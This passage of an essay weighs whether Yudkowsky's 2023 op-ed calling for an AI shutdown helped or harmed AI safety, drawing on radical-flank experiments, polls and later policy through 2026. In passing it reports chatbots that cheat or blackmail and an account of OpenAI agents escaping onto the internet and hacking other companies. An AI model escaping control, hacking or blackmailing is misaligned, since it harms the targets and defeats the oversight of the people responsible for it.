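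This strategy fits awkwardly with the popular version of the Overton-window defence, in which an extreme demand works by making a compromise look reasonable. MIRI feared that the usual political process would produce such a compromise, weakening legislation until it no longer protected anybody. It wanted policymakers to believe that misaligned superhuman AI would kill their own children, and expected strong laws only if they believed it. Trying to convince them of this is closer to the open argument that Overton himself seems to have favoured.

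MIRI also made a smaller request than an immediate shutdown. It asked governments and AI labs to build an "off-switch", meaning the agreements, controls on computing power and procedures they would need if they later decided to halt dangerous development. This sounds almost bureaucratic by comparison, so MIRI may benefit from the contrast whether or not it intends to.

In 2025 Raemon described two workable ways to move the Overton window. A cautious speaker says things slightly outside it and picks battles carefully. A blunt speaker makes bold claims with real conviction and doesn't look vulnerable to attack for misspeaking. Raemon thought that going halfway fails, and that the blunt approach takes skill and a reputation that most people trying it lack. He believed it would make a big difference if even one of Bengio, Hinton, Dario Amodei of Anthropic or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind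 switched to the blunt approach. By this standard, Yudkowsky had the conviction in 2023 but left himself badly open to attack.

### Experiments on radical flanks

Social scientists have tested part of this argument on other movements. A movement's radicals can change how much support its moderates get, which is called the radical flank effect. The effect is positive when the radicals make the moderates look sensible by comparison, and negative when the radicals' bad reputation spreads to the moderates.

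Radical tactics usually reduce popular support for the movements that use them. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff reported this effect for extreme protest in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020). In a draft of that paper, people's identification with the movement fell from 2.70 after moderate protest to 2.48 and then 2.28 as the tactics grew more extreme.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, separated what a radical group wants from what it does, which makes their work unusually useful for judging the op-ed. In their first experiment, 1,116 people read about an animal-rights group. Some read that it wanted better conditions on factory farms, others that it wanted to end all human use of animals for food. The group also either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, doused meat trucks with blood and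 entrails and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a different, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

The second experiment, with 1,656 people, varied a climate group's goals and tactics. The group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its activists either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Average support for the moderate group was as follows.

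| Other group's agenda | Other group's tactics | Support for animal-rights moderates (7-point scale) | Support for climate moderates (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Moderate | Radical | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.80 |

Across both agendas, radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal-rights experiment and from 69.31 to 73.15 in the climate one. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical agendas had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment, though they made people identify somewhat more with the moderates in the animal-rights one. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts actions more than words because groups write their stated aims with an audience in mind.

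Yudkowsky's op-ed combined a radical agenda, a worldwide shutdown, with an ordinary tactic, a magazine article. In the table, moderates facing a group like that did slightly better than moderates facing a wholly moderate group, by 0.22 and 1.75 points. With roughly 280 and 410 people in each condition, gaps of that size could easily be chance. In the animal-rights experiment, the radical agenda cut support for the group that held it from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused. If the same holds for AI, the op-ed reduced support for Yudkowsky but had little effect on support for the more moderate six-month letter, which some people hoped it would make look sensible and others feared it would discredit.

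The airstrike sentence complicates this, because Simpson and colleagues counted advocating violence as a radical tactic. Readers who thought Yudkowsky had called for violence may have reacted to him as they would to a group that throws stones. In that case, the moderates may have gained a little from the reading that his defenders worked to correct.

Simpson and colleagues also warn that their design favours contrast, because participants read about the two groups one after the other and no opponent argued that the groups were the same. They suggest that opponents who succeed in linking the two could weaken or even reverse the effect. The study also found that radical tactics increased support for a moderate organisation but did not change people's views on climate policy or on animal issues generally. The Overton-window defence of the op-ed depends on a shift in views about policy, and more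 support for a moderate organisation is at most a step towards that.

A survey of a real protest produced a similar split. Social Change Lab, a British research group, had YouGov question the same 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, the motorway around London. (Ostarek and colleagues later published the research in *Nature Sustainability*.) Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Support for climate policies also rose, but no more among those people than among others, and if anything slightly less. The researchers attributed the general rise mostly to COP27, the UN climate summit taking place at the same time.

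The summit might also explain why Friends of the Earth gained, since people who follow climate news would hear more about every climate group. Social Change Lab answered that, if so, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have come with greater support for climate policies, and it didn't. This is a reasonable reply, though one forum commenter doubted that all of the 92% who said they had heard of Just Stop Oil knew that its tactics were radical.

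Later experiments give less support to the Overton-window defence. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, researchers asked 8,001 French people about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the movement and support for climate policies. A more moderate group did not benefit. Other researchers found less harm. In a survey experiment by Joly, people disliked obstructive protest but did not significantly change their support for the activists' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports similar results in studies of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, who turned against disruptive activists but not against the wider movement.

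How moderates respond to a radical may explain some of the disagreement. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that a radical flank increased support for a moderate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions instead of endorsing them. People then saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more. If this carries over to AI, the critics who publicly rejected Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal did more to increase support for AI safety moderates than the colleagues who defended him. Distancing themselves would be awkward for moderates who privately think he is right.

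The effect may also depend on the reader and may not last. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, studied how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, affected attitudes to the milder Fridays for Future. They used a language model, checked against human raters, to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When Last Generation had been heavily covered over the previous 30 days, articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future than coverage of Fridays for Future itself would predict. So did comments at left-leaning outlets, while comments at right-leaning ones became less favourable. Over longer periods the benefit disappeared, and the effect turned negative in comments at left-leaning outlets. Any contrast created by a single article from March 2023 would probably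 have faded within months unless somebody kept repeating the demand, as MIRI has done.

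## What happened to opinion and policy after the op-ed

If the op-ed discredited AI safety, then after March 2023 public worry about extinction should have stalled, prominent people should have avoided the subject, and opponents should have kept bringing up the airstrike. If it widened the Overton window, mainstream figures should have moved towards stronger demands, and some of them should have credited Yudkowsky. Neither outcome would support or undermine the honesty defence.

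The record counts against the more dramatic versions of both accounts, but they are otherwise hard to refute. Critics can say that concern would have risen faster without the op-ed, and defenders can explain the lack of a halt by saying that discussion has to come first.

### Public opinion

Many Americans were already worried about AI before TIME published Yudkowsky's op-ed. Monmouth University (2023) telephoned 805 adults in the last week of January 2023, two months before the op-ed. It found that 55% were at least somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015. The same share wanted a federal agency to regulate AI roughly as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. People who had heard a lot about recent AI developments were about as worried as people who had heard little, so it is doubtful that one article could move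 the figure much.

The best long-running series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared it with four other recent surveys. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited, or more than five to one, compared with about two to one in 2021. Nearly all of that change came early, as the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023 and has hardly moved since.

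The op-ed appeared between those two surveys, but so did GPT-4, the FLI letter, Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and the CAIS statement. Millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time in between, since it was only two weeks old during the December survey. Pew asks about daily life, so someone could answer "more concerned" while thinking only about cheating at school.

Worry about extinction itself has probably grown. Roser cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38% of them "very" concerned. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, 25% were "very worried". The two pollsters used different words, and Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, which is easy to agree with. When Quinnipiac had earlier made people choose between AI helping humanity and threatening it, 54% chose the threat, according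 to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. Wording may therefore explain part of the 18-point rise since Monmouth's poll. But there is no sign of the drop in worry one would expect if the op-ed had made people stop taking extinction seriously.

Most Americans also want AI to slow down. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% thought so in February 2026, while 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported almost the same result from a poll of 2,140 adults in late September, with 64% answering too fast and 8% too slow. That majority included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. dxu had feared in 2023 that AI would become a partisan issue, and on some questions it has. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns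 are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious.

Somebody who thinks AI is moving too fast doesn't necessarily want what Yudkowsky wants. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry was a line of self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He might support a slowdown and still think it absurd to risk a nuclear war over a computing facility.

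No pollster seems to have tested the op-ed or its message directly. Rethink Priorities ran the poll closest in time, asking 2,444 American adults about an AI pause and the risk of extinction on 14 April 2023, sixteen days after publication. But the letter had come out just as recently, and Rethink Priorities questioned people only once, so its poll could not separate the op-ed's effect from the letter's. There is little evidence of how people reacted to the article itself, beyond the forum user who sent it to four friends.

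### Scientists, executives and lawmakers

Two months after the op-ed, in the CAIS statement of 30 May 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies said the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

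The statement is some evidence against the credibility objection. Some critics had feared that the op-ed would do the most harm inside the labs, but three lab leaders endorsed its central worry before the summer. That doesn't mean Yudkowsky persuaded the signatories. Altman had written about the danger in 2015, and Hinton had left Google at the start of May to speak freely. The statement also proposed no policy, so people could sign it without supporting a moratorium. One LessWrong user thought it was nuts that something so obvious had ever been outside the Overton window.

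Government policy also moved, though not very far. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Yudkowsky had wanted a cap on computing power, but the order only required reporting above that threshold, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The White House had already told reporter Peter Doocy about its "comprehensive process" the day after the op-ed, so Yudkowsky can take little credit for the order.

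Yudkowsky returned to a wide audience in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares of MIRI. The New York Times profiled him that month in Roose's *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), whose headline borrowed the op-ed's slogan. In an anniversary post, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) call the book an instant bestseller and list admirers as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Bengio. They add that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026. They chose these examples themselves and naturally chose praise. Still, if the op-ed had finished Yudkowsky as a public figure, he would not have had such varied admirers two years later.

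Other readers were scathing. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run a company called Mechanize, wrote in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that AI safety had no central argument but did have a "central figure", Yudkowsky. The critics of 2023 had feared this kind of association. But the three mainly attack the book's reasoning, and their objections don't depend on Yudkowsky having mentioned an airstrike. They argue that a theory which makes predictions only about future superhuman systems cannot be tested on today's. The book cites chatbots that cheat or blackmail, but they reply that these are human vices and so not evidence of alien motives. They also reject the claim that engineers will get only one try, because they expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages in which people can notice problems and fix them.

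In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a six-month pause in 2023, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Bannon and Glenn Beck, whose novel had popularised the cynical reading of the Overton window.

This fits the Overton-window defence better than any of the other evidence, because the same organisation had moved a good part of the way towards Yudkowsky's position. But its statement did not mention force and would have allowed large training runs that fell short of superintelligence. The organisers had also watched AI improve for two and a half years, and the book had come out only a month earlier. Either could have moved them without the op-ed.

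ControlAI, a campaign group, has tested whether politicians will listen to plain talk about extinction. Alfour, who devised the campaign, writes in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that experts warned him that extinction and binding regulation were too far outside the Overton window for politicians and advised him to talk about "current issues". In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 backed its campaign. Alfour concludes that worrying about respectability was a mistake, because most politicians had never heard the argument and needed information more than persuasion.

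The count is ControlAI's own, and lawmakers who agree to a briefing are probably more open-minded than those who don't. Signing up to a campaign is also much easier than voting for a law that has trade-offs. Still, 112 supporters is hard to reconcile with the idea that Yudkowsky had made lawmakers in Westminster unwilling to be associated with warnings about extinction. The count also doesn't show that he made them more receptive. If Alfour is right that most lawmakers hadn't heard of the danger, the op-ed hadn't reached them. Alfour's campaign is evidence for speaking bluntly about extinction, but it doesn't show how lawmakers respond to blunt talk of airstrikes.

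The biggest shift among executives came on 12 September 2026, when the four largest AI labs all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei had published the most detailed plan. He wanted outside evaluators to have offices, badges and laptops inside the labs, and he wanted governments, eventually including authoritarian ones, to coordinate the slowdown. Huamani (2026) wrote in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that such proposals weren't new but had "found new life" as warnings about rogue AI grew louder.

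The warnings had a recent cause. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe how OpenAI's agents got out onto the internet that spring and began hacking other companies in July. Those events were enough to make an executive nervous without the 2023 op-ed.

### Airstrikes as national security policy

The airstrike idea is a closer test, since critics thought it the most damaging part of the op-ed. It reappeared in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a country close to dominating the world with superhuman AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to cyberattacks and, if those failed, physically attack the datacenters. They called the resulting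 standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Their paper drew plenty of criticism, but much of it was about whether the deterrent would work, for example whether a country could tell how close its rival was. Few people called them unhinged. Some of the difference is surely due to who they were. They also wrote mainly about what frightened governments would do in their own interest, and they placed bombing after many milder steps. Yudkowsky told governments what they ought to do and went from an agreement to an airstrike within a paragraph. His case also depended on a very high p(doom), whereas a general can fear a rival's superweapon without accepting any such estimate.

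The paper reopened the argument about the op-ed on LessWrong. One user said people had tried to convince him that Yudkowsky's mention of force was among the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy, and kept showing him Twitter threads in which opponents mocked it as proof. He thought the damage was real but that they misunderstood it, and that policy people now avoided the subject mostly for fear of committing a gaffe. davekasten, who works in Washington policy circles, was baffled, and said the gaffe there would be to call something a major national security threat and then rule out military force.

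A third participant thought the idea was sound enough but badly presented for security officials, because Yudkowsky had not described any steps between diplomacy and bombing, or explained how countries would reach an agreement, track the chips and detect cheating. Officials rarely have time to assess an argument from first principles, so they needed concrete evidence or expert opinion. The same participant had worried in 2023 that the op-ed would make AI safety as a whole look bad. By 2025 the worry had faded, because so many different people were concerned about AI that each could say "I'm not like those folks". ThomasW had predicted much the same within days of the op-ed's publication.

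By September 2026, a Washington think tank was discussing strikes on datacenters. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a former Obama administration official, said American agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures, including military strikes, to stop China from reaching AGI first. A Futurism story, reposted by Mark (2026) in *A former Obama official is now talking about bombing Chinese data centers*, mocked this as a plan to bomb the competition "to smithereens". According to an AI-written summary in OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), the recommendation was widely criticised as reckless. At least one reader who checked Stokes's report could not find the bombing quotations that journalists attributed to it, so Stokes may have been misreported in the same way as Yudkowsky.

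In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon datacenters in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. After that, security analysts had an obvious reason, unrelated to Yudkowsky, to discuss such attacks.

Strikes on datacenters evidently could still be discussed after the op-ed. But Stokes wanted to keep China from getting AGI first, while Yudkowsky wanted to keep everyone from getting it and had written that anyone talking about arms races was a fool. If Yudkowsky did help make such strikes discussable, some of the people now discussing them want to win the AGI race, which he hoped to stop.

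### Opponents, and the halt that never came

Opponents did use the op-ed. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, which was widely read in the technology industry. He wrote that people who feared extinction held an extreme and unscientific position and were already calling for physical violence, and he gave this as a reason to question their motives. He very likely had Yudkowsky in mind. The essay illustrates the credibility objection, since it used the most extreme proposal from one group against everyone in it. It's unclear whether Andreessen changed any minds, because many of his readers were already enthusiastic about AI.

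Later critics of AI safety have often made their case without relying on the op-ed. Greenwood's *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (2026) portrays AI safety researchers as too strange, comparing them to drone bloggers who fear that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) dismisses the threat of an AI apocalypse as industry hype that serves the companies and misdirects opposition and regulation. A more tactful op-ed in 2023 would not have satisfied either critic.

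No government has adopted anything like the worldwide moratorium that Yudkowsky demanded. Two days after the labs endorsed a slowdown, Trump rejected it, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He objected that China would gain an advantage, an argument he could have made against even the mildest pause. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters doubt the federal government can regulate AI properly, much as they did in 2023.

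The absence of a halt does not refute the Overton-window defence, because a policy can become discussable long before anyone enacts it, and Yudkowsky expected to fail. But the lack of a halt does limit what defenders can say for the op-ed so far, and it lends some support to Ben Landau-Taylor's argument in the magazine *Palladium* that if activists convinced Washington of AI's importance, the government would pour money into military AI instead of stopping it. Trump's answer and Stokes's proposal also lend some support to that argument.

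### Why timing cannot settle the cause

The op-ed's effect on opinion and policy is hard to isolate. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the FLI letter, the op-ed, Hinton's resignation and the CAIS statement all came within six months, and Pew ran one of its two surveys before nearly all of them and the other after. ChatGPT could account for almost all of the 14-point rise between the surveys and the op-ed for none of it, or each could account for a little. Any effect is even harder to trace in 2026, after three more years of AI progress.

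TIME may also have wanted the op-ed because readers were already interested in the danger. Concern would then have kept rising afterward even if the op-ed had changed nobody's mind.

Opposite effects could also cancel out. If the op-ed alarmed some readers into supporting regulation but alienated an equal number of machine-learning engineers, a national poll would show little or no gain because engineers are so few. Losing those engineers might still do more harm than the added public support did good.

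An experiment could have separated some of these effects by randomly assigning people to read the op-ed, the letter, both or neither, then asking them a month later what they thought of a treaty, a licensing agency and the people who propose them. The best time to run it was the spring of 2023, when most Americans had never heard of Yudkowsky. Researchers could still run it today, but participants would already have seen three years of headlines about AI, including those from the summer when AI systems broke into other companies' computers.
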